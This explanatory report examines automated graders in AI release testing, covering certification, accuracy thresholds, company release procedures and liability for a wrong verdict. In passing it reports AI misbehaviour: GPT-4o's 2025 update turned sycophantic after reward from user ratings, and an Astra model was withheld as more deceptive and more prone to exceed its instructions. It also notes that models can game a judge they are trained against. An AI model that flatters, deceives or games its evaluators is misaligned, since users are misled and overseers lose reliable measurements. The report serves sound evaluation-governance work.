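Essay scoring differs from release testing in two important ways. Low and high essay scores are both fairly common, so a random sample contains plenty of each, while harmful responses may be only one in fifty. Also, a model can get thousands of practice attempts against the judge used in release testing if a developer trains it with that judge, whereas a student doesn't get that much practice against the scoring engine.

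### Laboratories: accrediting competence

Laboratories that test drinking water or building materials often seek accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for the competence, impartiality and consistent operation of testing and calibration laboratories. An accreditation body assesses the laboratory and specifies which tests the accreditation covers. The laboratory has to validate any methods it develops, estimate the uncertainty of its measurements and monitor its results, for instance by testing the same samples as other laboratories and comparing results.

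An AI evaluator could go through a similar assessment, showing that it knows the error rates of its judge models, uses qualified people to label responses and keeps adequate records. Assessing the evaluator suits a fast-moving field better than certifying one grader, because the evaluator can replace its judge and validate the new one under the same procedures. Failure-First proposes adapting ISO/IEC 17025 in this way for the most consequential assessments, but acknowledges that no accredited AI safety laboratories exist.

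Certifying a grader is difficult because there are no reference materials to test it against. A water laboratory can check its instrument on a purchased sample with a known amount of lead, but an AI evaluator has only labels from people, who may disagree. Two accredited evaluators could both follow their procedures correctly and report different failure rates because they define harmful help differently. Giving them the same confidential set of responses would reveal the difference but wouldn't settle which definition is better. Accreditation also doesn't guarantee any particular result, so a developer would still need to know how the grader performed on its own chatbot.

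### Minimum accuracy by level of consequence

Some proposals require more from a grader when more depends on its verdicts. Failure-First suggests these minimums:

| Use of the result | Accuracy | Kappa | Labelled examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal research and academic papers | 50 percent | 0.20 | 30 |
| Published rankings and marketing | 70 percent | 0.40 | 50 |
| Regulation and insurance | 85 percent | 0.60 | 100 |

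The project chose these numbers after problems with its own very small judge models. One graded 10,944 results before someone checked 20 of its verdicts and found only 15 percent correct. Its replacement was right about 70 percent of the time, and the project made that the minimum for published rankings. That figure also came from 20 verdicts, so the judge's true accuracy could be from about 48 to 85 percent. In a later test, the replacement wrongly flagged 12 of 39 harmless responses. Failure-First concedes that it didn't derive the thresholds from an analysis of acceptable error and wants people to review the proposal before it informs policy.

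The proposed minimums would let some bad graders through. Grader A from the earlier comparison misses 40 percent of harmful responses. On a sample in which 3 percent of responses are harmful, its accuracy is 98.7 percent and its kappa about 0.73, so it easily meets the standard for regulation. On a sample that is half harmful, it is only 80 percent accurate and fails. Failure-First asks for a sample that covers every verdict category but doesn't fix the proportions, so a developer could choose a mix that favours its grader. The project also asks for results by category and the direction of errors, which would reveal the problem, but sets no minimum for either. Separate limits on misses and false alarms, as in the specimen certificate, would prevent a bad grader from passing this way.

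*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) proposes another kind of requirement, with safety tests that become stricter as clinical risk rises. In two of its risk tiers, nobody may deploy a judge until every critical safety dimension has been tested. For the fraud test, this rule would stop a developer from using a judge that hadn't been tested on fraud against relatives, however well it did on fake invoices. The rule would complement error limits well, but a single minimum for a whole tier can't replace them, because the accuracy a grader needs also depends on the release threshold.

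### Objections to certifying graders

The most practical objection is that models change faster than certifiers can renew certificates. If only the judge model is new, the certifier can run it on the stored responses, whose human labels are still valid, and may finish in a day. If the tested system is new, people have to label its responses. At the specimen's sample sizes, with two experts taking three minutes per response, this takes about 220 hours of work, not counting the search for 200 harmful examples.

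A short validity period helps with slow changes, but not if the supplier updates the judge the day after the certificate is issued. Changes to the judge therefore have to trigger requalification, as well as set dates. The schedule also has to be realistic. Failure-First suggests rechecking a grader every month or every 500 uses, whichever comes first. The fraud test uses its grader 1,200 times, so the team would have to stop twice during a run to recheck it.

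Developers may also tune their graders to pass a public certification test. Hidden test sets make this harder, but a developer can still get past them through repeated attempts. Suppose a developer submits 20 different graders, each of which actually misses 10 percent of harmful responses. If their results are independent, there is about a 48 percent chance that at least one passes the specimen's test for misses by luck. The certifier should limit the number of attempts, publish how many each developer made, and test later attempts on new examples.

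The systems being graded may also behave in ways that the certification sample didn't include. This is the hardest objection to answer, because a certifier can't collect examples of behaviour that nobody has seen, but it can require random checks while the grader is in use. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* recommends combining these checks with a confidence sequence, an uncertainty interval that stays valid however often someone looks at the results. The protocol still needs a trial on real agent evaluations with live judges. Random checks are also slow to reveal rare failures, so the certificate shouldn't cover new kinds of system until someone has tested the grader on them.

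Certification is attractive because it would save labeling work, but that exclusion removes much of the saving. If every new system needs fresh labels, certifying a grader mainly helps developers reject bad graders early. It would probably be more useful to certify the method and accredit the people who use it, since both can stay in force while the graders and the tested systems change. Texas already does something similar when it keeps its scoring procedure but refits the engine for each year's students.

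Finally, people may take "certified grader" to mean "safe model". Failure-First makes the related point that disclosure only works if readers understand it and have the power to reject a poor evaluation. A certifier could require anyone who cites the certificate to state its error limits and permitted uses. That would help regulators and auditors more than the general public, who may only see the word "certified".

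## When an automated verdict decides a release

Even a certified grader is sometimes wrong, and how much that matters depends on what the developer does with its verdict. Suppose the grader in the invented fraud test had scored prompt 212 correctly, which would have put the chatbot at 2.25 percent, over its 2 percent limit. The developer could have given that result any of four roles:

- One input among several: the leadership looks at the score alongside other evidence and may release the chatbot anyway.
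- A trigger for closer review: a score over the limit sends the responses to fraud experts, who report to the leadership. A score within the limit triggers nothing.
- A default that people may override: the chatbot stays unreleased unless a named person decides otherwise and gives reasons. If the score is within the limit, the release goes ahead unless someone stops it.
- A binding gate: the release follows the score in both directions, and nobody at the company can change that.

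A written policy may not show what role a verdict has in practice. A better test is whether the decision would have changed if the grader had given the opposite verdict and the people involved had known nothing more. If so, the verdict decided the release, even if the policy calls it one input among many.

Whether an automated verdict decides a release can depend on whether it is a pass or a fail. A trigger brings in the experts only after a fail, so a pass is almost binding. Under that rule, the false pass on prompt 212 would have decided the release.

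This test is hard to apply to past releases. If a developer's last 20 models all passed and it released them all, that record is compatible with any of the four roles. The developer can get better evidence by asking the decision-makers to write down, before they see the score, what they would do if it were good and if it were bad. If they would release the model either way, the score has no influence on the decision.

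### What the developers' procedures provide

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) relies on automated tests called "scalable evaluations". Each has an "indicative threshold", a score OpenAI chose in advance as a sign that a model may have a dangerous capability. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, which can ask for a "deep dive" such as testing by human experts. The group then makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject.

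Formally, OpenAI treats the automated score as a trigger for review and one input into a "holistic judgment". But if a model stays below the indicative thresholds, the review group may conclude that the model lacks the capability and recommend no further action. A grader that rejects correct answers could therefore decide the outcome by keeping the score below the thresholds. OpenAI plans periodic deep dives to validate the automated tests, which should catch some of these errors.

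The framework also has rules that look binding. OpenAI won't deploy a model with "High" capability until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk, and it will halt development of a "Critical" model until it has specified adequate safeguards. But people decide whether a model has reached either level and whether the safeguards are good enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary, argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it doesn't state how much assurance the safeguards must provide.

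In August 2026, OpenAI couldn't rule out that its Astra model had Critical cybersecurity capability, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused any work on the model that didn't meet stricter security requirements, without waiting for a final determination. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that further evaluations had put the model at the Critical level, the first time it had given a model that designation. This changed the conditions for release, and OpenAI released Astra later that month.

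OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to internal use, and again before external release. The company judges the evidence and decides whether the model passes. OpenAI writes that it "may" review these determinations with the Safety Advisory Group. Under the 2025 framework, the group receives a report on every covered model, so the new wording could mean a looser procedure or just be a shorter description of the same one.

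OpenAI's clearest default applies to training and internal use, where automated systems investigate suspicious activity by its models and raise alerts. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The burden of proof therefore falls on those who want to continue.

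Anthropic has moved further from a release gate. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The company substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. The version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has sections on regular risk reports, external review and governance.

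Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the first under the rewritten policy, uses evaluation results to inform broader judgments. For example, it rates the risk of sabotage by the company's models as "very low but not negligible" and the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons as low but substantially uncertain. Anthropic concludes that its development and deployment to date pass a societal cost-benefit test.

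A threshold can also apply when no test result has crossed it. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that accelerates AI research, and either observed or expected progress can meet it. In an amended securities filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met this threshold because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than what it had observed from current models. Reversing a grader's verdict on a current model would probably not have changed that conclusion.

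The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework combines a trigger with human approval. The company sets alert thresholds on early-warning tests to flag a model before it reaches a "critical capability level". If a model reaches such a level, the company makes it generally available only after a governance body has approved a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable.

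None of the three companies' policies formally lets an automated score alone decide whether to release or block a frontier model. The policies are much less clear about how much weight the scores get. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rated the published frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The ratings ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent.

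The researchers found that most companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development, and often didn't make clear who would make the final decision or who could veto it. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. With commitments this vague, outsiders can't predict what a company will do after a bad result, or check afterwards whether it kept its word.

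The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, since AI risk management is much younger than aviation safety. But a company that adopted the best practices found among the 12 would have scored 51 percent, so companies could make more specific commitments. Stelling and colleagues assessed written commitments, which may differ from what companies do, and Anthropic has since rewritten its policy.

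Outsiders may soon learn more about OpenAI's practice. Transluce is examining the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations, and is one of four outside assessors that signed agreements with the company in November 2026. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI and Transluce plan to follow this with about eight weeks of work in early 2027, when Transluce would also see how evaluation results inform release decisions.

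### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI gave good test results more weight than its own experts' doubts and released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI describes the decision in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

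OpenAI had four main kinds of evidence before the release. Offline evaluations used fixed datasets to measure things such as mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. Safety evaluations could block a release, but they focused mostly on harm by malicious users. Experienced staff spent time talking to the model, which the company called "vibe checks". A small number of users tried the update in an A/B test, which compares two versions by measures such as thumbs-up ratings and usage.

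The offline evaluations generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some of the expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but sycophancy wasn't explicitly on their list of checks, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy, so no grader could have failed the update for it.

The company then had to decide whether to hold back the update based only on these subjective concerns. It launched because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

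The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

By the test above, the measurements decided the release, even though no rule required OpenAI to release a model with good results. The company describes the choice as whether to withhold the update "despite" those results, and it would probably have waited if the results had been bad and the testers just as uneasy. The measurements included ratings from real users as well as automated evaluations, so grading software was only part of the problem.

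The user ratings were also less independent than they looked. OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believes helped make the model more agreeable. The A/B test used the same kind of ratings, so a model that had learned to please users would probably do well on it.

Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, hallucination and personality as grounds for blocking a launch, and to block launches over qualitative concerns even when A/B tests look good. It also began adding sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process. It planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes to let volunteers try a model early.

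### What makes human sign-off real

A developer can require a person to approve every release and still leave the decision to the grader, if that person usually goes along with the verdict. Experiments in other fields suggest this is a serious risk.

In 1999, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 students monitor instruments in a simplified flight simulator. All the students had gauges that were always right, and half also had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, students with the aid caught it about 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for those without one. When the aid recommended something the gauges contradicted, students followed the aid about 65 percent of the time. The missed events are the closest parallel to a false pass, because in both cases nothing prompts the person to check.

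Expertise only partly protects people from wrong automated suggestions. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers deliberately gave wrong suggestions for 12 of the 40 mammograms in the main set. The least experienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 percent. The figures don't show how well the radiologists would have done without suggestions.

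People can also distrust software too much. In experiments that Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey published in 2015, people became less willing to use a forecasting algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. A release committee that has just learned of a grading error may give too little weight to the grader's next verdict. None of these experiments involved release decisions, where a group may have days to discuss the evidence, so their rates won't apply directly to those decisions.

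A second signature alone may not help much. In a later simulator study by Skitka's group, two-person crews made about as many of these errors as people working alone. In another study, people made fewer errors when the researchers held them accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. The second finding is a reason to record who approved a release and why, whatever legal responsibility a signature carries.

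Reviewers also need to see the raw outputs. Someone who reads only that the fraud test had a failure rate of 2.0 percent can't tell what happened on prompt 212. As in an audit, the reviewer should read a sample of outputs, including some that passed, before seeing the grader's scores. In a 2021 experiment, Zana Buçinca and colleagues gave 199 people a nutrition task with advice from an AI. They found that designs that made people think for themselves, such as having them decide before they saw the advice, reduced overreliance more than explaining the advice did. Participants liked these designs less, so a developer may have to insist on them.

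The reviewer needs enough time to read the responses. Reading 100 of them at three minutes each takes five hours, which is impossible if the summary arrives an hour before the launch meeting. The reviewer must also be able to stop the release without permission from the people who want it. OpenAI's testers could raise concerns about GPT-4o, but the company still launched it.

Developers can check whether sign-off works by occasionally planting a wrong verdict in a practice review, much as the researchers did with the mammograms. If reviewers approve nearly all of the false passes, their sign-off adds little protection.

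### Binding gates or discretion

The main argument for a binding gate is that it resists commercial pressure. A company that wants to launch can easily find reasons to discount a bad result. Anthropic had plausible reasons for calling its manipulation score for Mythos 5.1 inconclusive, but a threshold does little to constrain a company that can decide whether a score counts after seeing it.

Anthropic's cost-benefit reasoning shows how pressure to release can influence even a careful assessment. Anthropic says the benefit of its development and deployment is that they keep the company in a position to do potentially beneficial things. Almost any delay weakens that position, so the argument favours release in nearly every close case. However, Anthropic had already judged the risks to be low.

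Fixed rules often do better than expert judgment. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies of predictions about health and behaviour and found that mechanical rules were about 10 percent more accurate than experts on average. The experts were clearly better in only a small minority of the studies. But researchers could check those predictions against what later happened, while a developer often can't tell whether a release rule was right to hold back a model.

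The argument for discretion is that graders make errors and tests leave things out. With Grader B from the earlier comparison, a binding gate would block a system whose true failure rate was half the limit. A binding gate would also have allowed the GPT-4o update's release, because nothing in the test suite measured sycophancy, and the uneasy testers would have had no power to stop it. Anthropic couldn't have relied on expected progress to meet its research threshold if only observed scores had counted.

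Companies that can choose whether to release a model sometimes hold it back. In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to exceed its instructions. According to ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model had improved in other ways but "didn't quite meet the bar". The public accounts don't show whether a fixed score required this decision or whether people weighed the results and decided.

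Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI credit for the decision but argues that a private company shouldn't be responsible for making it. Binding gates have a similar problem, because a company that sets its own gate can usually rewrite it. Anthropic (2026) describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary, and Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened commitments without clear justification. A gate binds a company only if someone else can enforce it, or if changing it is at least slow and public.

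Supporters of gates can also point out that the best examples of discretion all involve caution. People were right to distrust the GPT-4o results and to restrict Astra before they were sure of its abilities. These cases are good reasons to let people stop a system that passes, but not to let them release one that fails.

### A one-way override

A developer could therefore let people override a pass but not a fail. In a test of dangerous capabilities, where a high score rarely rules out release, people could treat a model as more dangerous than its score suggests, but never less. Under this rule, Anthropic would have had to apply whatever its policy requires at the manipulation threshold until a better test cleared Mythos 5.1.

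Some current policies contain half of this rule. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to block launches on qualitative concerns even when the measurements look good. Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 of its policy that it can still pause development even where the policy doesn't require it. But neither statement prevents people from overriding a fail.

Suppose a developer tests 100 systems, of which 20 are unsafe. The automated test wrongly passes 6 of the unsafe systems and wrongly fails 8 of the safe ones. Reviewers then check the systems that passed, and stop half of the unsafe ones and 5 percent of the safe ones. If they are also allowed to override fails, they release half of the safe systems that failed, but also a fifth of the unsafe ones.

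| Rule | Unsafe systems released | Safe systems held back |
|---|---|---|
| Binding gate | 6 | 8 |
| People may override only a pass | 3 | 11.6 |
| People may override either verdict | 5.8 | 7.6 |

With these numbers, full discretion does about as well as the gate, because the reviewers stop some unsafe systems that passed but release about as many that failed. If pressure led them to release half of the unsafe systems that had failed, the total would rise from 5.8 to 10. The one-way rule is the best of the three as long as releasing an unsafe system is at least one and a half times as bad as delaying a safe one. If reviewers deferred to every pass, the rule would work the same as the gate, but it can't release more unsafe systems than the gate does.

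A faulty test could block a good system indefinitely, so developers need a way to correct the grader without overriding it. Someone outside the release team should confirm the fault, and the team should then use the corrected grader to rescore every prompt, not just those that failed.

Blocking a new chatbot can also leave people using a worse one, if the version already on the market would fail the same test by a wider margin. The developer should therefore test the old version as well, and restrict or withdraw it if it fails. Exempting any model that is safer than the current one would be simpler, but a developer could then release a series of models, each slightly safer than the last, without any of them passing the test.

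If no one can override a failing verdict, a product team may instead ask for a higher limit or an easier rubric, or rerun the test until the model passes. To prevent this, the developer would need to finalize the limit and the grading components before testing begins, count every run, and treat any later change to the limit as an override.

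## Who answers for a wrong verdict

Freezing the grading components before a test works only if every part stays the same, and a developer that rents its judge model from another company can't guarantee that. Suppose an outside validator tested the judge for the invented fraud test in March and approved it. In May, the supplier replaced the judge with a newer version under the same name and told nobody. The new version mistook the opening warning in the third response to prompt 212 for a refusal and gave the response a 0, when the old version would have given it the 2 it deserved.

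That one error kept the chatbot within its 2 percent limit, and an executive signed the release in June. By autumn, criminals had used the chatbot to write messages that seemed to come from banks, and 300 people had lost $20,000 each.

### What "responsible" can mean

Asking who is responsible for those losses can mean at least five things:

- Causation: whose actions helped bring the losses about?
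- Duty: who was supposed to prevent them?
- Accountability: who owes the victims an explanation?
- Blame: who deserves criticism for what they did or failed to do?
- Liability: whom can a court order to pay?

Different parties may cause a wrong verdict, deserve blame for it, owe an explanation and have to pay. The supplier's engineers helped cause the false pass by updating the judge, but they may deserve little blame if the update made it more accurate overall and the contract allowed it. The evaluation team had a duty to check that its grader still worked. The executive owes the victims an explanation even if she asked sensible questions and got wrong answers. A court can also make a company pay without finding that anyone there behaved badly, as sometimes happens when a manufacturer sells a defective product.

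The criminals deserve the most blame. But that doesn't excuse the people whose job was to make the chatbot hard for criminals to use.

### The problem of many hands

In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands," the difficulty of saying who is morally responsible for a decision when many officials contribute to it. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied this idea to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), listing it as one of four barriers to accountability.

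The fraud case has all four barriers to accountability. Several organisations contributed to the verdict. People tend to accept bugs as inevitable, so the supplier can present the judge's mistake as nobody's fault. The executive can blame the computer by pointing out that the grader passed the chatbot. Software companies often claim ownership rights while disclaiming liability, and the supplier's terms may let it change the judge at any time.

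In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), Nissenbaum, A. Feder Cooper, Emanuel Moss and Benjamin Laufer return to the subject and argue that machine learning raises the barriers to accountability, partly because developers can treat errors as an unavoidable feature of statistical systems. That excuse is partly true for graders, since a grader with a 10 percent miss rate will miss harmful responses even when everyone does their job. But the developer still has to explain why it set a release limit that didn't account for those misses.

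Ibo van de Poel and colleagues defined the problem more narrowly in 2012, as arising when a group is responsible for an outcome but none of its members is. The fraud case could fit that definition too. The supplier's terms allowed updates, the validator's report named the version it covered, the evaluation team followed a checklist that didn't mention versions, and the executive saw a recent validation report. Each has a fair excuse, yet the developer could easily have added a version check to the checklist. It makes sense to hold the developer responsible for that omission and to assign the check to a named person before the next release.

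People can also make the opposite mistake of blaming one person for everything. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where someone with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails. An executive who signed off after an hour with a one-page summary could end up in that position, so the blame a signatory deserves depends partly on the conditions that make sign-off real.

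### Four principles for dividing responsibility

One way to divide responsibility is by control, so that whoever could have changed the outcome answers for it. Another is by benefit, so that those who profit from an activity also bear its costs. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for putting the cost of accidents on whoever could have avoided them most cheaply. A fourth principle holds people to duties they have accepted, for example in a contract or public promise.

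| Party | Control | Benefit | Cheapest prevention | Duty undertaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Replaced the judge | Usage fees | One notice to all its customers | None, unless it promised notice or a fixed version |
| Developer | Chose the judge and released the chatbot | Revenue from the chatbot | Rescoring some stored responses | Set a 2 percent limit |
| Validator | None after its report | A fixed fee | Stating that approval ends when the judge changes | Tested the March version |
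| Executive | Could have stopped the release | Perhaps a bonus | Asking which version the validator tested | Signed the release |

The principles conflict most over the supplier. It alone controlled the update, but it earned little from the chatbot and may never have promised to keep the judge unchanged. The validator had no control in May, so it has little to answer for unless it agreed to monitor the judge after approving it.

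If responsibility falls on whoever could have prevented the error with the least effort, that could be either the supplier or the developer. Suppose the developer's evaluation team keeps ten stored responses that give a warning and then comply, and the new judge gets 60 percent of such responses wrong. Rescoring all ten would take minutes and would miss the problem only about once in 10,000 times (0.4¹⁰). With just two such responses, the check would miss it 16 percent of the time. The check works even if the supplier never warns anyone. But if the supplier has 200 customers, one notice could take less work than 200 separate investigations.

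The principles conflict less if each is used for a different purpose. Control matters most for blame, since it is unfair to criticise people for what they couldn't change. Cheapest prevention works well for assigning duties before anything goes wrong. Benefit is a reason to make a company pay even when it was careful, and duties undertaken show what others could reasonably rely on. The principles still conflict over money, because making the developer pay gives the supplier no reason to send notices unless a contract lets the developer recover the cost from the supplier.

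### Should the developer always bear final responsibility?

The case for making the developer answer every time runs as follows:

1. The developer decides whether to release the chatbot.
2. It chooses the judge, the rubric and the validator, so it can insist on better ones.
3. It earns the revenue from the release.
4. If victims had to work out which party was at fault, many would get nothing.
5. A developer that pays can recover the money from a supplier or validator that was at fault.
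6. Therefore, the developer should always bear final responsibility.

The point about victims is hard to answer. The 300 people in the example probably don't know that a judge model exists, let alone that its supplier changed it in May. But someone can owe victims compensation without deserving blame. "Always" is also doubtful in three kinds of case.

In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), New York's highest court held Buick liable to a car owner injured when a wheel collapsed. Another company had made the wheel, but Buick could have found the defect by inspecting it. The silent update is similar, because rescoring stored responses would probably have exposed it. But a judge model could also have a defect that no reasonable check would find, such as passing harmful text only when it contains one rare phrase. In that case, the developer couldn't have made a better decision. It could still be fair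 to make the developer compensate the victims, because it profited from the release, but a supplier that knew about the defect and hid it would deserve the blame.

Suppose a validator negligently copied the developer's labels instead of producing its own, and its contract limits its liability to its $150,000 fee. If the victims lost $6 million, the developer would bear at least $5.85 million, even if the validator was mostly to blame. That isn't entirely unfair, since the developer accepted the limit and could have bought insurance. But the developer often won't be able to recover the money from the validator, especially when the validator is a small nonprofit.

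A regulator could also require a particular grader, and this may happen soon. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that requires annual independent audits of major frontier developers, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). In an essay quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for compulsory third-party tests and for blocking or reversing the release of models that fail.

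A developer can't insist on a better grader if the regulator has chosen the grader, but the developer still controls the release as long as it may run other tests and hold back a model that passes. If the regulator knew that its grader mistook warnings for refusals but kept requiring it, the regulator would owe the public an explanation and perhaps a share of the compensation. It would also have to answer to developers for false alarms, because they couldn't release a good model that the required grader had failed.

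A narrower rule works in all three cases. The developer should first explain the release and compensate the victims. It can then recover as much as possible from anyone who hid a defect, broke a promise or worked carelessly. If the developer can't pay, victims should be able to claim from those parties directly.

### The developer's duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act also puts the main duties on the developer, which it calls the provider. The strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", a category that presumptively includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Under Article 55, providers of these models must:

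- evaluate them with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and document adversarial testing;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- track, document and report serious incidents;
- maintain adequate cybersecurity.

Their technical documentation must also cover the evaluation criteria, the metrics and how the provider identifies limitations. The Act sets no rules specifically for automated graders, but a developer that hadn't checked its grader since an unannounced update would struggle to show that its evaluation reflected the state of the art.

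It is less clear whether the fraud test would count. The EU's Code of Practice specifies four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Providers must consider other risks too, but a developer could argue that ordinary bank scams don't reach the scale of a systemic risk.

The supplier of a general-purpose model must keep its documentation up to date for those who build the model into their own AI systems. A grading program is arguably such a system, so the supplier could breach this duty by silently updating the model in a way that made the documentation wrong.

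Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal. The fines don't go to victims. The Commission dropped a proposed directive on AI liability in 2025. The EU's new product liability rules cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but they exclude purely financial losses, so the fraud victims would have to rely on national law.

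### Audits as evidence in California

SB 813, the California law that creates the voluntary tier of verifiers, also affects court cases that claim an AI system caused harm. According to the text on GovBuddy, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," such a case. The law doesn't create liability solely for failing to meet one of those standards.

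In its summary on Mondaq, the law firm calls the wording's exact meaning unclear but suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. The wording could also help plaintiffs. An auditor's report must describe the audit's limitations and how to fix any deficiencies, so it could show that a developer knew about a problem and released the model anyway.

In the fraud case, the developer could tell the court about the March validation if that validation followed an identified standard. The victims could reply that the validator had tested a different AI judge. A court should give the validation little weight unless the developer can show that its results still applied. Developers also cannot rely on this rule for much yet, because the state has until May 2027 to publish its criteria for verifiers.

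Another California law removes one of Nissenbaum's barriers. AB 316, in force since January 2026, stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This covers both the supplier of an AI judge and the developer that used it. Either can still argue that they took reasonable care, or that something else caused the loss.

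### When a certifier pays: the breast-implant cases

The most developed example of liability for a wrong approval comes from medical devices. A French company, Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), made breast implants with an unauthorised industrial silicone. PIP needed an audit of its quality system to get the European CE mark, and the German company TÜV Rheinland did the audit as its "notified body". After the fraud came to light in 2010, PIP became insolvent, and many women sought compensation from TÜV Rheinland instead.

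Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000, arguing that the delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP wasn't using the approved silicone. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) that a notified body had no general duty under the rules then in force to make surprise inspections, test devices or examine business records. But if evidence suggested that a device might not comply, the body had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The court left liability to national law, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim later that year.

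French courts were tougher on the same company. Jones Day (2019) reports that France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, focused on a statement by TÜV Rheinland's auditors that they had checked PIP's raw-material records. The court reasoned that, having said this, the auditors should have investigated further, and might then have noticed that PIP had bought far too little approved gel for the implants it sold. This reasoning applies the principle of duty undertaken, since the auditors had gone beyond what the European rules always required.

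In February 2021, an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence upheld two judgments against the certifier, TÜV Rheinland. The court accepted claims from 13,456 women and rejected those of 6,205 others because their documents didn't show that they had the certified implant model (Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence, *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon*, 2021). It ordered the company to pay each successful claimant €3,000 (DW, *PIP breast implants*, 2021), or about €40 million in all.

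In another case, the Cour de cassation (2023) listed the warning signs. PIP had bought too little approved gel to make its implants, and none in 2004. The auditors had also found large, recurring departures from the approved quality system. The court held the certifier's subcontractor liable because its auditors played down these problems, recommended keeping the certification and gradually grew closer to PIP.

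TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) gives the company's side. It emphasises that criminal courts found the company to be a victim of PIP's fraud, and that its role was to check PIP's procedures, not the finished implants. It also points out that the Cour de cassation overturned all or part of several appeal judgments and sent the cases to a court in Lyon. But the court overturned at least one of those judgments partly for a reason that went against the certifier. The lower court had dated the duty to make surprise visits from September 2006, even though it had found earlier warning signs.

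Two French rulings in 2024 again addressed liability for missed inspections (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, 2025, in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*). In January 2026, almost 16 years after the fraud came to light, a court in Toulon awarded final compensation to 371 women, ranging from €6,000 to €47,000 according to their lawyer (EFE).

These cases suggest how a court might treat the validator of a judge model. Under the rule in Schmitt's case, a validator that tested the March version and heard nothing more would have no general duty to keep checking. But if it also received run logs from the developer showing a new version number or a sudden fall in flagged responses, and did nothing, it would look much more like the auditors who had PIP's purchase records. CMS's *French PIP/TÜV decision* adds that a manufacturer's fraud won't always protect a certifier if a thorough inspection could have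 found it, so a developer's silence about an update might not protect a validator either.

The comparison is limited because no California law requires a developer to have its judge validated. EU law made the notified body part of the process for selling the implants, and the Court of Justice held that its involvement was meant to protect patients. Victims in California would first have to persuade a court that the validator owed them a duty of care.

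### Lawsuits over developers' testing

Several lawsuits against AI companies attack how they test their models. The claims below are allegations.

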